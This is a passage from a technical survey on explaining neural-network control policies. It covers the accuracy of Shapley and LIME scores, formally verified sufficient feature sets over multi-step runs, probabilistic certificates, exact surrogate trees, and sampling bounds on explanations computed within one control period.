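$$\sum_{C} \frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|C|}\,|C|\,(n-|C|)}\Big(h(C) - h(\emptyset) - \sum_{i \in C}\phi_i\Big)^2,$$

subject to the condition that they sum to $h(F) - h(\emptyset)$. The sum runs over all subsets except the empty and the full one. If it includes all of them, the solution is exactly the Shapley values. KernelSHAP uses a random selection.

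*Improving KernelSHAP* (2020) shows that the estimates converge to the right values as the sample grows, but it has only experimental evidence on whether they are biased. In 250 runs on one prediction from census data, almost all of the error was random variation. The method needs very few subsets when features contribute independently of one another. *Shapley Values* (2025) points out that the estimate is then exact as soon as the sampled subsets are varied enough for the regression to have a unique solution. Features usually don't contribute independently in a policy that switches abruptly from one action to another.

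*First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026) proves a theorem for the general case. It splits the error after $m$ sampled subsets into ordinary sampling error and a remainder. If $h$ is bounded and the sampling error has its usual size, the remainder becomes negligible once $m$ is of order $n \log^4 n$ for KernelSHAP, or $n \log^2 n$ for Leverage SHAP. Leverage SHAP, the subject of *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* (2024), is more likely to sample subsets that have more influence on the regression. For 40 features, these expressions come to roughly 7,400 and 540. The theorem applies to the differences between the scores and their average, which is enough to recover the scores because the average is known to be $(h(F) - h(\emptyset))/n$.

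Those figures are only orders of magnitude because the bound contains unspecified constants. The bound also limits the average squared error over many repetitions, not the probability of a large error. By Markov's inequality, though, if the average squared error is $M$, the squared error exceeds $M/\delta$ with probability at most $\delta$. An engineer who needs a definite number of samples is better off using the formula from Hoeffding's inequality, even though it probably gives a larger number than necessary.

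### Training a network to output the scores

Sampling has to be repeated for every state, whereas an amortised explainer does most of the computation in advance. *FastSHAP* (2021) trains a network to output Shapley values in one pass. Beechey and Şimşek adapt the idea to policies as FastSVERL, which trains two networks for behaviour scores.

The masking network learns $h$. It receives a state in which some readings have been replaced by a value that no real reading takes, and it tries to predict the policy's action probability:

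$$\mathcal{L}(\beta) = \mathbb{E}_{s,a,C}\,\big|\pi(a \mid s) - \hat h_{s,a}(C;\beta)\big|^2.$$

It can't always succeed, because it can't distinguish states that differ only in the hidden readings. Its squared error is lowest when it outputs the average over those states, which is $h(C)$.

The score network learns the Shapley values from KernelSHAP's regression, averaged over states and actions:

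$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{s,a,C}\,\Big|h_{s,a}(C) - h_{s,a}(\emptyset) - \sum_{i \in C}\hat\phi_i(s,a;\theta)\Big|^2.$$

The method then shifts every score by the same amount so that the scores have the right sum. In the two-feature example, the loss is lowest at 0.5 for the swing and 0.3 for the lean. These sum to 0.8 instead of 0.5, so the method subtracts 0.15 from each, which gives the correct scores of 0.35 and 0.15.

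Beechey and Şimşek prove that the global minimum of each loss gives exact values in every state the policy visits with positive probability. They assume that the network can represent the true values, that training reaches the global minimum, and that the training states come from the policy's own distribution. Outcome scores need another network, trained by reinforcement learning to predict the return when readings are hidden. Beechey and Şimşek offer no proof for this network, because convergence of deep reinforcement learning is an open problem.

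The theorem gives no error bound for a network trained in practice, which probably hasn't reached the global minimum. It contains no $\varepsilon$, $\delta$ or number of updates. The loss is also an average over states, so it can be low while the scores in a rare state are badly wrong. Checking that the scores have the right sum doesn't help, because the correction ensures this for any network. If the scores should sum to 0.5, an untrained network that outputs zero for both features would end up with 0.25 for each.

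The experiments use versions of Mastermind, a game in which the agent guesses a hidden code and gets clues after each guess.

| Version | Features | States | Scores checked against exact values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mastermind-222 | 8 | 53 | Behaviour, outcome, prediction |
| Mastermind-333 | 15 | Over 100,000 | Behaviour, prediction |
| Mastermind-443 | 24 | At least 43 million | None |
| Mastermind-463 | 36 | At least 280 billion | None |

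In Mastermind-222, all three networks used for the outcome scores reached a mean squared error below 0.01, which corresponds to being off by less than about 0.1. That is fairly accurate for returns, which range from −2 to 1 in this game, but it is a weak standard for action probabilities, since the untrained network in the two-feature example is also off by 0.1 on each score.

Errors also passed from one network to the next, so networks trained on an earlier network's approximate output were less accurate than those trained on exact values. For behaviour scores, Beechey and Şimşek avoided this by dropping the masking network and using the policy's output in one randomly chosen recorded state that shares the known readings. This matched the accuracy of training on exact values and halved the total training time. The method needs recorded states with identical readings, which is realistic in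 Mastermind but not for a pole's angle.

In the larger games, training settled after roughly a million updates per network, and this number hardly grew with the size of the game. That is encouraging for the amount of training needed, but it isn't evidence that the scores are accurate. Beechey and Şimşek caution that a low loss may only mean that the score network has learned to explain the masking network, including its mistakes. A high loss wouldn't prove the scores inaccurate either, because $n$ scores generally can't reproduce $h$ for all $2^n$ subsets even when they are exactly right.

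A test after training can provide the missing guarantee, using the same statistics as for surrogates. The engineer fixes the explainer, draws independent states, computes reference Shapley values for them by a slow method, and counts a state as a failure if any of the explainer's scores is off by more than a chosen margin. If 459 states produce no failure, the explainer stays within the margin in at least 99% of states, with 99% confidence. With four inputs and 1,000 evaluations per subset, the reference values take 7.3 million evaluations, or about 12 minutes in the running example. The margin has to allow for sampling error in these values. With 36 inputs, the engineer would have to estimate the reference values from sampled subsets.

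### When the policy keeps changing

Some controllers keep learning during use, so an explainer trained on an earlier policy goes out of date. Beechey and Şimşek trained a Mastermind-222 agent and its explainer at the same time, varying the number of explainer updates per policy update. With one or two explainer updates, the error in the prediction scores jumped when the agent's return rose sharply, because the explainer still reflected the earlier policy. With 10 or 50, the error stayed relatively low throughout.

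The error was also low at the very start, but only because the true scores and the untrained explainer's outputs were both close to zero. The true scores were near zero because the untrained policy's actions and value estimates hardly depended on the features.

An explainer that learns alongside the agent has to use states recorded under earlier policies. FastSVERL weights each recorded state by $\pi(a \mid s)/\pi_t(a \mid s)$, the probability of the recorded action under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that took it. In Mastermind-222 this reduced the error, but not to the level reached with states from the current policy. In a small grid world, the weights increased the error until the experimenters rescaled them to sum to one in each batch. Some remaining error is to be expected, because the ratio corrects for one action, while the frequency of a state depends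 on all the actions that led to it.

None of these runs bounds the error after the next policy update. A test on 459 states applies only to the policy tested, so a controller that updates its policy every minute would need a new test every minute.

### Local linear models

LIME, another common source of importance scores, fits a linear model around the current input $x$ and uses its weights as the scores. It draws $m$ neighbours $z_i$, queries the model $f$ at each, and minimises

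$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^m \kappa_x(z_i)\,\big(f(z_i) - w \cdot z_i\big)^2 + \psi(w),$$

where $\kappa_x$ gives closer neighbours more weight and $\psi$ penalises complicated models. Unlike a Shapley value, the result does make predictions, so an engineer can measure how wrong they are. But a low average error over the neighbourhood leaves open whether the linear model is right in the cases a user cares about most, those that look the same as the current one according to the explanation.

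In *Probabilistic Linear Explanations*, Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) connect the two errors. All inputs take the value +1 or −1, and the explanation $w$ may use at most $k$ of them. It must also be anchored, which means that it reproduces the model's output at the current input, $w \cdot x = f(x)$. Neighbours keep each input's value with probability $1/(1+e^{-\sigma})$, independently of the others, so a larger $\sigma$ gives a tighter neighbourhood. With the loss $\ell(y,y') = \frac{1}{4}(y-y')^2$, the errors are

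$$F(w) = \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(w \cdot z, f(z))\big], \qquad R(w) = \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f(z), f(x)) \,\big|\, w \cdot z = w \cdot x\big].$$

The fidelity error $F$ is the average over the whole neighbourhood. The relevance error $R$ covers only neighbours that the explanation can't tell apart from $x$. For a classifier with outputs +1 and −1, it is the share of them that get a different answer. The lemma states that

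$$R(w) \le (1+e^{-\sigma})^k\,F(w).$$

The proof starts from the neighbours that look like $x$. An anchored explanation predicts exactly $f(x)$ for all of them, so $R$ is its error within that group. The group includes every neighbour that matches $x$ on the $k$ inputs used, so its probability is at least $(1+e^{-\sigma})^{-k}$. Dividing $F$ by this probability gives the bound, as for any region. With $k = 5$, the bound is $4.8F$ at $\sigma = 1$ and $1.3F$ at $\sigma = 3$.

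Koriche and colleagues tested this on neural networks trained on 16 tabular datasets, explaining ten inputs in each. LIME's explanations were never anchored. They often had a lower fidelity error than the anchored ones, but their relevance error was higher on 15 of the 16 datasets. On Nomao, a dataset about web data, LIME's relevance error was 0.405, compared with 0.225. On the four datasets where they varied the sample size, more data didn't help LIME, and the anchored methods did better with 100 samples than LIME did with 100,000. The comparison somewhat favours the anchored methods, since Koriche and colleagues designed them for this measure and ran LIME with its default settings, but the gap on Nomao is large.

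$F$ has to be estimated from samples. With 100 inputs, $k = 5$, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the bound requires about 2.9 million of them. At $\sigma = 1$ the lemma then multiplies the tolerance by 4.8, so the relevance error may be 0.48 higher than estimated. Reducing this margin to 0.05 takes about 263 million samples for one state, which is more than seven hours of evaluations in the running example. The bound requires so many samples because it holds for every possible explanation at once. To check one finished explanation, an engineer can instead draw neighbours that look like $x$ and query the model on those. If 459 of them all get the same answer as $x$, the relevance error is below 1% with 99% confidence.

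The lemma was proved for classifiers with two outputs and for models with one bounded numerical output, not for policies. Extending it to a policy with two actions is easy on the output side, because at any single state such a policy is a classifier. The inputs are harder to handle. The experiments split each numerical input into up to four ranges, with a yes-or-no indicator for each, and flipping the indicators independently can put the pole's angle in two ranges at once, or in none. If cart-pole's four variables had four ranges each, only about 2.6% of the neighbours at $\sigma = 1$ would be possible states, and a policy that takes real sensor readings as input couldn't be run on the rest.

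### Exact scores and wrong predictions

Even a Shapley value computed without error can fail to determine what a policy does in other states. For example, two hypothetical controllers have the pole's angular velocity as their only input, and it is equally likely to be anywhere between −50° and 50° a second. The first pushes right whenever the velocity is positive, and the second pushes right whenever it is between −25° and 25° a second. At 20° a second both push right, and each does so half the time overall, so the velocity's exact Shapley value is 0.5 for both. At 30° a second the first pushes right and the second pushes left, a difference that nobody could predict from those values.

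*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a limit on methods that are complete and linear, such as Shapley values. Complete means that the scores sum to the change in output, and linear means that the scores for a sum of two models are the sums of their scores. For any moderately rich class of models, including neural networks, these methods can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model behaves, for instance how it responds to small changes in the input. This is a worst-case result, so the scores may still be informative about a particular controller, but someone has to check that they are.

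They recommend defining the task first and then querying the model directly. An engineer can find out whether the controller would still push right at 30° a second by evaluating the policy at that value, which takes 0.1 ms in the running example. The lemma on linear explanations is compatible with the impossibility result because it guarantees a low relevance error only if the fidelity error is low, and measuring the fidelity error also requires querying the model around the current input.

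A different impossibility arises when inputs are strongly correlated. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of features can then be faithful, stable and complete, and includes a computer-checked version of the proof. For the cart with two sensors for angular velocity, training can produce equally good policies, some relying on sensor A and others on sensor B. A faithful ranking puts A first for some policies and B first for others, a stable one keeps the same order for all of them, and a complete one must put one sensor above the other.

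One solution the paper proposes is to rank features over an ensemble of models. That makes sense for a scientist who wants to know which measurements carry information. It would be a mistake for a controller in use, because monitoring requires identifying the sensor this network relies on, and an average over other networks can't do that. An engineer with a single fixed policy can instead give up stability and keep the ranking faithful. A and B may then swap places in the ranking after retraining without any visible change in how the cart moves, and a monitor that still uses the old ranking would watch the wrong sensor.

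## Can an explanation be certain, and what does allowing a small error save?

Importance scores don't show what a policy would do in other states. If a set of features is sufficient, the policy chooses the same action in every state that shares those feature values. A computer can prove this for every possible input if the network is small. Such proofs take a lot of computation and the sets can be large, so it may be worth accepting a guarantee that fails in, say, 1% of cases.

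### Sets that hold for every input

A set $E$ of features is sufficient for the action in state $s$ if

$$\forall x:\quad \big(x_i = s_i \text{ for all } i \in E\big) \;\Rightarrow\; \pi(x) = \pi(s).$$

The set of all features is always sufficient, but it explains nothing. A sufficient set is minimal if removing any one of its features makes it insufficient, and minimum if no sufficient set has fewer features. A contrastive example is a set of features that can change the action when they vary while the others stay fixed.

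*Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2023) illustrates these definitions with a toy network. The network has three inputs, each 0 or 1, and chooses between two actions, here called A and B. For the input (1, 1, 1), it scores A at 15 and B at −4, so it chooses A. To find which inputs are enough for this choice, the paper uses a verifier, a program that either finds an input with specified properties or proves that none exists. A set of inputs is sufficient if the verifier proves that the network never chooses B while those inputs keep their current values.

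The greedy deletion algorithm starts with all three features and tries to remove each in turn:

| Feature to remove | Query: can B occur while these features stay at 1? | Result | Set afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 and 3 | No | {2, 3} |
| 2 | 3 | No | {3} |
| 3 | None | Yes, for example at (1, 0, 0) | {3} |

The algorithm needs only one query per feature, because if removing a feature from a larger set allows B, removing it from a smaller set does too.

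The result depends on the order in which the algorithm tests features. If it starts with feature 3, the verifier proves that features 1 and 2 are sufficient, so the algorithm removes feature 3. It must then keep both of the others, because (0, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 0) both lead to B. The algorithm ends with {1, 2}, which is minimal but twice as large as the minimum set {3}. Blanc, Lange and Tan (2021), in *Provably efficient, succinct, and precise explanations*, note that a model with $d$ features can have one minimal set of size 1 and another of size $d-1$. A good order would help, but Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026), in *FAME*, point out that choosing one requires knowing which features matter, which is what the explanation is supposed to reveal.

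Contrastive examples can be used to find the minimum sufficient set. At (1, 1, 1), the toy network has two minimal contrastive examples, {1, 3} and {2, 3}. Every sufficient set must contain at least one feature from each, because otherwise all the features of one example could vary and the action could change. The smallest set that meets this condition is {3}. Finding such a set, called a minimum hitting set, is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast in every case, but existing solvers can often find one.

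### Explaining several steps at once

An investigator may want to explain a whole manoeuvre. For a run of $k$ steps with states $s_1, \dots, s_k$ and actions $a_1, \dots, a_k$, Bassan and colleagues look for one set of features per step, $(E_1, \dots, E_k)$. They also use a transition relation $T(x, a, x')$, which specifies the states $x'$ that can follow state $x$ after action $a$. The sets explain the run if, for all $x_1, \dots, x_k$,

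$$\bigwedge_{t=1}^{k-1} T\big(x_t, \pi(x_t), x_{t+1}\big) \;\wedge\; \bigwedge_{t=1}^{k} \bigwedge_{i \in E_t} \big(x_{t,i} = s_{t,i}\big) \;\Rightarrow\; \bigwedge_{t=1}^{k} \pi(x_t) = a_t.$$

In words, every possible run that matches the recorded values of the chosen features must contain the same actions.

Suppose the toy network's input changes from (1, 1, 1) to (1, 0, 1) and the network chooses A both times, in a system where the third input never changes. Knowing that the third input was 1 in the first step is then enough to determine both actions, so $(\{3\}, \emptyset)$ explains the run. An engineer who explains each step separately gets $(\{3\}, \{3\})$, because the separate calculations don't take into account that the third input stays the same. This explanation is correct but larger than necessary, and the excess tends to grow with the number of steps.

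Unrolling accounts for the transitions. The engineer links $k$ copies of the network through the transition relation and runs the greedy algorithm on the whole chain, treating it as a single network. Verifying a neural network is NP-complete, and in the worst case the time grows exponentially with the network's size. For a 14-step run with eight features per state, the greedy algorithm makes 112 queries, each on 14 copies of the network.

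Bassan and colleagues' incremental method needs only one copy per query. It starts by fixing every feature of every step at its recorded value, then removes features from the first step only. Because the later states can't vary, it only has to check whether the first action can change. When it moves to the second step, the features it kept in the first already guarantee the first action, so the query can treat that action as known and include only the transition it causes. In the toy run, the first round leaves {3}. In the second round, the third input must already be 1, so the method can remove all three features.

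The incremental method can also search for a minimum explanation, but it must then combine every sufficient set for one step with every sufficient set for the next. The reverse method looks for contrastive examples instead. Small ones are often easy to find because neural networks tend to be sensitive to small changes. The method searches each step separately, then works backwards to check whether the system could have reached the changed state. In the second toy state, changing the third input alone leads to B. The third input must have the same value in both steps, so the contrastive example for the whole run is $(\{3\}, \{3\})$. If the system always reset that input to 1 between steps, the change would be impossible and the method would discard the example. The smallest hitting set of the remaining examples is the explanation. The worst case is still exponential in the number of steps,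 but the backward search ends early if an example depends on only one or two earlier steps.

Under the formula above, the incremental method's result isn't always minimal and the reverse method's isn't always minimum, though Bassan and colleagues claim they are. Suppose a policy's only input is a signal that never comes back on once it has gone off, and the policy chooses A only while the signal is on. In a two-step run with the signal on throughout, both methods keep both readings. But the second reading alone satisfies the formula, because a signal that is on in the second step must also have been on in the first. The claims hold if an explanation of an action may use only readings up to the step where the action is taken. Most people would probably want that condition, since a later reading can't have caused an earlier action.

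### The GridWorld experiment

Bassan and colleagues tested the methods on GridWorld, in which an agent moves up, down, left or right on a 10-by-10 grid to reach a target. The eight inputs are the coordinates of the agent and the target, and the readings of four sensors for nearby obstacles. They trained ten agents by reinforcement learning, each a network with two layers of eight neurons, and recorded ten runs of 6 to 14 steps per agent. They explained every opening stretch of each run, from the first step alone to the full run, which gave 931 cases. The time limit was three hours per step, so a 14-step case could take up to 42 hours.

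| Goal | Method | Average time | Average number of features | Cases solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal set | Unrolling | 304 s | 33 | 98% |
| Minimal set | Each step alone | 1 s | 34 | 99.9% |
| Minimal set | Incremental | 1 s | 18 | 99.7% |
| Minimum set | Unrolling | 405 s | 14 | 29.8% |
| Minimum set | Each step alone | 4 s | 35 | 98.3% |
| Minimum set | Incremental | 1,396 s | 7 | 17.9% |
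| Minimum set | Reverse | 39 s | 7 | 99.7% |

Explaining each step separately doesn't guarantee a minimal or minimum set for the whole run, even if each step's set is minimal or minimum.

The averages include only solved cases, which makes the weaker methods look better. Unrolling found a minimum set in only 29.8% of cases, presumably the easy ones, and still took ten times as long as the reverse method, which solved nearly all cases. Also, 600 of the 931 cases are short runs of six steps or fewer. Even so, one second is 50 control periods in the running example.

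The largest "minimal" set that unrolling returned had 112 features, which is every input of a 14-step run. That set can't be minimal, because the target never moves, so its position in the first step determines its position in every later step. The tool may have kept features whenever a query ended without an answer, but the paper doesn't discuss this.

The explanations can be short enough to read. In one eight-step run with 64 inputs in total, five inputs are enough to force the whole path. Four come from the first step, and the fifth is a sensor reading from the sixth step.

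GridWorld is an unusually easy test because each coordinate has ten possible values and each sensor three, which makes only 810,000 combinations. An engineer could run the network on all of them and look up the answer to any single-step query. A verifier is more useful for continuous readings, such as the laser distances in the paper's other test, a navigation task for a wheeled robot called TurtleBot. The networks in that test had two layers of 32 neurons, and the runs had at most eight steps. The incremental method took 764 seconds on average to find a minimal set, not much less than the 1,084 seconds for unrolling. The reverse method found a minimum set in 267 seconds on average and solved 96.8% of cases. Explaining each step alone took one second but gave sets of 24 features on average, compared with six for the incremental method.

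Bassan and colleagues also checked whether the features with the highest importance scores form sufficient sets. They took as many top-scoring features from LIME and SHAP as the reverse method had needed. For single steps in GridWorld, LIME's set was sufficient in 15% of cases and SHAP's in 2%. For runs of seven steps or more, neither method's set was ever sufficient. The test is strict, because few sets of the smallest possible size are sufficient, and one extra feature might have made some of the failed sets sufficient. Still, the results confirm that the features with the highest scores needn't determine the action.

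### Larger networks

Two newer methods prove sufficiency for larger networks by replacing exact calculations with conservative bounds. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three input features, whose values are 0, 1 and 1. The second and third are held fixed, while the first may vary between 0 and 1. Passing these ranges through the network layer by layer shows that the score of the chosen class stays between 46 and 55, while the score of the other class stays between 15 and 22. The choice therefore can't change, so the second and third features are sufficient.

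To save time, the method merges neurons that behave alike into a smaller network whose output is a range that always contains the original's output. Any set of features that is sufficient for the smaller network is also sufficient for the original. The reverse doesn't hold, so the first set may contain features the original doesn't need. The method then enlarges the network step by step, and the set shrinks until it is minimal for the original. An engineer who stops early still has a sufficient set, but it is larger.

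Boumazouza and colleagues speed up the search by freeing many features at once, that is, by letting them all vary. Checking the features one at a time can't justify this. In the toy network, each of the three features can vary alone without changing the action, but if features 1 and 3 vary together, B can occur. Their method therefore computes a linear upper bound on how far each rival class $i$ could get ahead of the chosen one. Let $b_i$ be the value of this bound at the current input, which is negative if the chosen class is safely ahead, and let $c_{ij}$ be the most that feature $j$ can add to it. The features in a set $A$ can all vary together if

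$$b_i + \sum_{j \in A} c_{ij} \le 0 \quad \text{for every rival } i.$$

For example, if $b_i = -10$ for the only rival and four features can add 2, 3, 4 and 6, the method can free the first three but not all four. Freeing as many as possible is a version of the knapsack problem, in which one packs as many items as a weight limit allows.

This method produced the first reported explanations of this kind for a ResNet, a deep image-recognition network, on the small colour images of the CIFAR-10 dataset. The ResNet is far larger than the GridWorld networks, but the guarantee is weaker because both newer methods let a free feature move only a limited distance from its current value, whereas in GridWorld it may take any value. For the cart, the guarantee might cover only velocities within 0.1 units a second of the current one. The bounds can also be so loose that the method can't free any feature.

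Both papers deal with classifiers. Their proofs extend to a single step of a deterministic policy with discrete actions, but not to runs of several steps, which need a transition relation. Exact methods are also improving. In *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, Vidal and Ferry (2026) cite analyses in which mixed-integer programming solvers, one of the tools for such proofs, have become a thousand to a million times faster since the early 2000s, partly because of better hardware. They still consider scalability an important challenge.

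### Why certainty is expensive

Theorists call a sufficient set a certificate and usually study functions of $n$ on/off inputs with two possible outputs. Blanc, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Certification with an NP oracle*, review how hard it is to find one. Checking that a given set is a certificate is coNP-complete, so probably no algorithm can do it quickly in every case. Finding a small certificate for a particular input is harder still. They prove that approximating the size of the smallest one to within a factor of $n^{0.99}$ would probably remain intractable even if a solver could instantly check whether any set is a certificate. With 40 features, that factor is 38.6, so the approximation would hardly be better than listing all the features.

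Blanc, Koch and colleagues, in *The Query Complexity of Certification* (2022), count how many times an algorithm must run a model it can't look inside. For an arbitrary function whose certificates have up to $k$ features, the number of runs grows at least in proportion to $2^k$, which is about a million for $k = 20$.

Monotone functions, for which switching an input on can never switch the output off, are much easier. A braking policy might be monotone if its inputs are alarms for nearby obstacles. When it brakes, the alarms that are off can't be reasons to brake, so the engineer leaves them off. The engineer then switches the others off one at a time, switching each back on only if the policy stops braking. The alarms still on at the end are a minimal certificate. This takes at most $n$ runs, because switching an alarm off is always the worst case. But ordinary training doesn't make a network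 monotone, so an engineer would have to design the policy to be monotone or prove separately that it is.

### Allowing some error

A probabilistic sufficient set needs to keep the action the same only in most cases. For a distribution $D$ over inputs, a set $C$ is an $\varepsilon$-error certificate for state $s$ if

$$\Pr_{y \sim D}\big[\pi(y) \neq \pi(s) \,\big|\, y_C = s_C\big] \le \varepsilon.$$

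In the toy network, holding the first input at 1 leaves four combinations of the other two. Only (1, 0, 0) leads to B, so if all combinations are equally common, {1} is a certificate with an error of 25%.

Allowing a tiny error can make a set much smaller. As an invented example, consider a policy with 20 on/off inputs that brakes whenever the first is on, except in the 19 states that differ from the current one in exactly one of the other inputs. A set that guarantees braking must contain all 20 features, because changing any one of them alone can stop the braking. But the first feature alone is wrong in only 19 of the 524,288 states where it is on, or less than 0.004%.

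Checking a probabilistic set is also easy, because it only takes sampling. Anchors, a method that Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2018, builds sets this way:

1. Start with the empty set.
2. For each feature not yet in the set, add it provisionally, draw random values for the features outside the set, and run the model on the results.
3. Keep the feature that gives the highest share of unchanged outputs.
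4. Stop when the samples show, with a chosen confidence, that this share is high enough. Otherwise go back to step 2.

For the toy network, adding feature 1 or 2 leaves the action unchanged in 75% of cases, while adding feature 3 leaves it unchanged in 100%, so Anchors would return {3}. As with a surrogate, if 459 new samples in a final check all give the same action, we can be 99% confident that the error is below 1%. It is still not certain that the set is sufficient. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* compared heuristic methods with its own and found that the heuristic sets were insufficient in most cases.

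Sampling controls the error of the set but not its size. Suppose a policy has 40 on/off inputs and pushes right exactly when the pole leans and swings in the same direction. If all input combinations are equally common, knowing only the lean or only the swing leaves the chance of a push to the right at 50%. Neither input looks more useful than the 38 irrelevant ones, so Anchors may add all 38 first. Blanc, Lange and Tan use a similar example to show that the greedy search can return nearly $d$ features when two are enough.

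### A theorem for most inputs

Their own algorithm chooses inputs by noise sensitivity, the probability that the output changes when each input has probability $p$ of getting a new random value. With $p = 0.1$, the noise sensitivity of the policy in the 40-input example is 9.5%. Fixing the lean or the swing lowers it to 5%, while fixing any other input leaves it unchanged. The algorithm repeatedly fixes the input that lowers noise sensitivity most, so here it picks lean and swing.

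These choices trace one path through a decision tree that approximates the whole model. The full tree may be too large to build, but explaining one state requires only that state's path. The algorithm then samples the features outside the set to estimate the error, and returns nothing if the error is too high.

Let $\mathcal{C}(f)$ be the average size of the smallest certain set over all inputs of a model $f$ with $d$ features. The theorem guarantees that, for at least a fraction $1-\delta$ of inputs, the algorithm returns an $\varepsilon$-error certificate whose size is at most polynomial in $\mathcal{C}(f)$, $1/\varepsilon$ and $1/\delta$. The number of queries is polynomial in the same quantities and $d$. The parameter $\delta$ is the fraction of inputs on which the algorithm may fail, not the failure probability of a test.

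The theorem is surprising because finding the smallest $\varepsilon$-error certificate is also hard. Deciding whether one with at most $k$ features exists is complete for NP$^{\text{PP}}$, a class of problems believed to be much harder than NP. If P ≠ NP, no efficient algorithm can approximate the smallest size to within a factor of $d^{1-\alpha}$, for any $\alpha > 0$. Blanc, Lange and Tan avoid these limits by letting their algorithm fail on some inputs and by comparing the size of its sets with the average for the model, not with the smallest possible set for each input.

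The size bound is too large to be useful in practice. If $\mathcal{C}(f) = 2$ and $\varepsilon = \delta = 0.1$, the expression in the proof exceeds $10^{58}$ features, before any hidden constants. An engineer can instead limit the set to, say, ten features and rely on the final sampling test, which is valid however the set was chosen. With $d$ features and paths of length $k$, choosing the set takes on the order of $d^2 k^3$ operations, or 1.6 million for $d = 40$ and $k = 10$, again before constants. The theorem also assumes on/off features and a uniform distribution over inputs, while most controllers have continuous readings and visit some states far more often than others.

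### Which values can the other features take?

The probability in an $\varepsilon$-error certificate is over the values of the features outside the set, not over the action in the current state, which the policy has already chosen. An error of 1% means that keeping the features in the set fixed and drawing the others from $D$ would change the action in 1% of draws. A different $D$ can give a different error and therefore a different explanation.

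In the toy network, {1} has a 25% error if the second and third inputs are independent and each is on half the time. If they are always equal, the error is 50%, because both are off half the time. If they are always opposite, the combination (1, 0, 0) never occurs, so {1} is sufficient without exception.

A uniform distribution is simple, but it gives states that never occur the same weight as those that do. It also doesn't exist for a reading without limits, such as a velocity, so the engineer has to choose a range, and that choice affects the result. The alternative is to consider only states that the system can reach. *From Black Box to Executable Logic* (2026) defines these for a finite system by starting with all possible initial states and repeatedly adding every state that any action could lead to, until no new states appear. This requires an exact model of the system. It also includes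 states that the explained policy would never enter, because it allows every action at every step. Sampling from recorded runs is better for explaining normal operation. By contrast, Elashkin and Grumberg's regions can include states that the system could never reach from the current one.

Restricting the states usually makes sufficient sets smaller, but it can hide which inputs the network depends on. In the earlier cart example, two sensors measure angular velocity, but the network uses only sensor A. If the readings can take any values, every sufficient set must include A unless the other inputs alone determine the action. If the readings must be equal, B can replace A, because fixing B also fixes A. An operator predicting normal operation can use either set, but a monitor for faulty sensors must use the one that includes A.

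### Surrogates that match everywhere

A guarantee that a surrogate takes the same action as the network in every state doesn't depend on a distribution of states. In *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers*, Chang, Dahlin and colleagues (2023) convert networks with discrete actions into decision trees that always take the same action. Their method covers networks built from ReLU neurons, which output the weighted sum of their inputs if it is positive and zero otherwise. As long as no neuron switches between these two cases, the network is a linear function of its inputs. A tree can therefore test which case each neuron is in, one after another, and then apply the matching linear function.

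An exact surrogate tree has 100% action agreement with the network and zero value gap, with no $\varepsilon$ or $\delta$. Anything proved about the tree therefore also holds for the network, whereas the proof that Bastani and colleagues' tree never loses at Pong applies only to the tree. Boumazouza and colleagues warn that a feature set computed from a surrogate may not be sufficient for the original model, but if the surrogate is exact, a set sufficient for one is sufficient for the other.

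The drawback is that the tree can be very large. A GridWorld network has 16 ReLU neurons across its two layers, which allow up to $2^{16} = 65{,}536$ combinations of active and inactive neurons. The TurtleBot networks have 64 neurons, which raise the limit to about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$. Many combinations can't occur, and Chang and colleagues' algorithm prunes redundant branches. In their tests, formal verification ran up to 21 times faster on the tree than on the network for mountain car, and up to twice as fast for cart-pole.

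Faster verification doesn't make the tree readable, though. Each question in the tree compares a weighted sum of the inputs with a threshold, for example "Is 0.8 × angle + 0.3 × angular velocity − 0.1 × position greater than 0.2?" A person could follow a few such questions, but a tree with thousands of them would be no easier to understand than the network.

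## How much of a guarantee fits into one control period?

In the running example, the explainer can evaluate the policy 100 times before the controller has to act. That is enough for a rough check of a simple rule around the current state. A tighter guarantee requires work before or after the control period, and a guarantee established beforehand usually covers states in general rather than the current one.

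### What 100 evaluations can establish

Suppose the explainer already has a rule for the region around the current state, such as "push right while the pole leans between 3° and 5° to the right". It draws 100 states from that region, in the proportions in which they occur, and compares the rule with the policy in each. At 95% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/0.05)}{2 \times 100}} \approx 0.136.$$

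The true local agreement rate is therefore within 13.6 percentage points of the observed one. If the rule is right in 90 of the 100 states, its true rate could be as low as 76.4%.

If the rule is right in all 100 states, the lower bound rises to $0.05^{1/100}$, or 97.0%. But a rule that is right in 99% of the region has only a 37% chance of being right in all 100, so the explainer should report a bound for whatever number of mistakes it finds instead of discarding every rule that makes one. An exact binomial calculation gives a lower bound of 95.3% for one mistake in 100 and 93.8% for two.

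As before, halving the error takes four times as many evaluations under Hoeffding's inequality and about twice as many if the test finds no disagreement:

| Margin under Hoeffding's inequality | Evaluations | Largest error if no state disagrees | Evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13.6 points | 100 | 2.95% | 100 |
| 6.8 points | 400 | 1.48% | 202 |
| 3.4 points | 1,600 | 0.74% | 405 |

These figures hold only if finding the rule used none of the evaluations. If the explainer uses 50 of the 100 evaluations to find the rule, only the other 50 can test it, and the guarantee is at most 94.2%. The explainer may instead try ten ready-made rules on the same 100 states and keep one with a perfect score, but the union bound then lowers the guarantee from 97.0% to 94.8%.

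The 95% confidence also applies to one explanation at a time. The controller acts 180,000 times an hour, so as many as 9,000 of the hour's bounds could be false on average. For all of them to hold together with 95% confidence, each may fail with a probability of at most 0.05/180,000. A perfect score then guarantees

$$\left(\frac{0.05}{180{,}000}\right)^{1/100} \approx 0.860,$$

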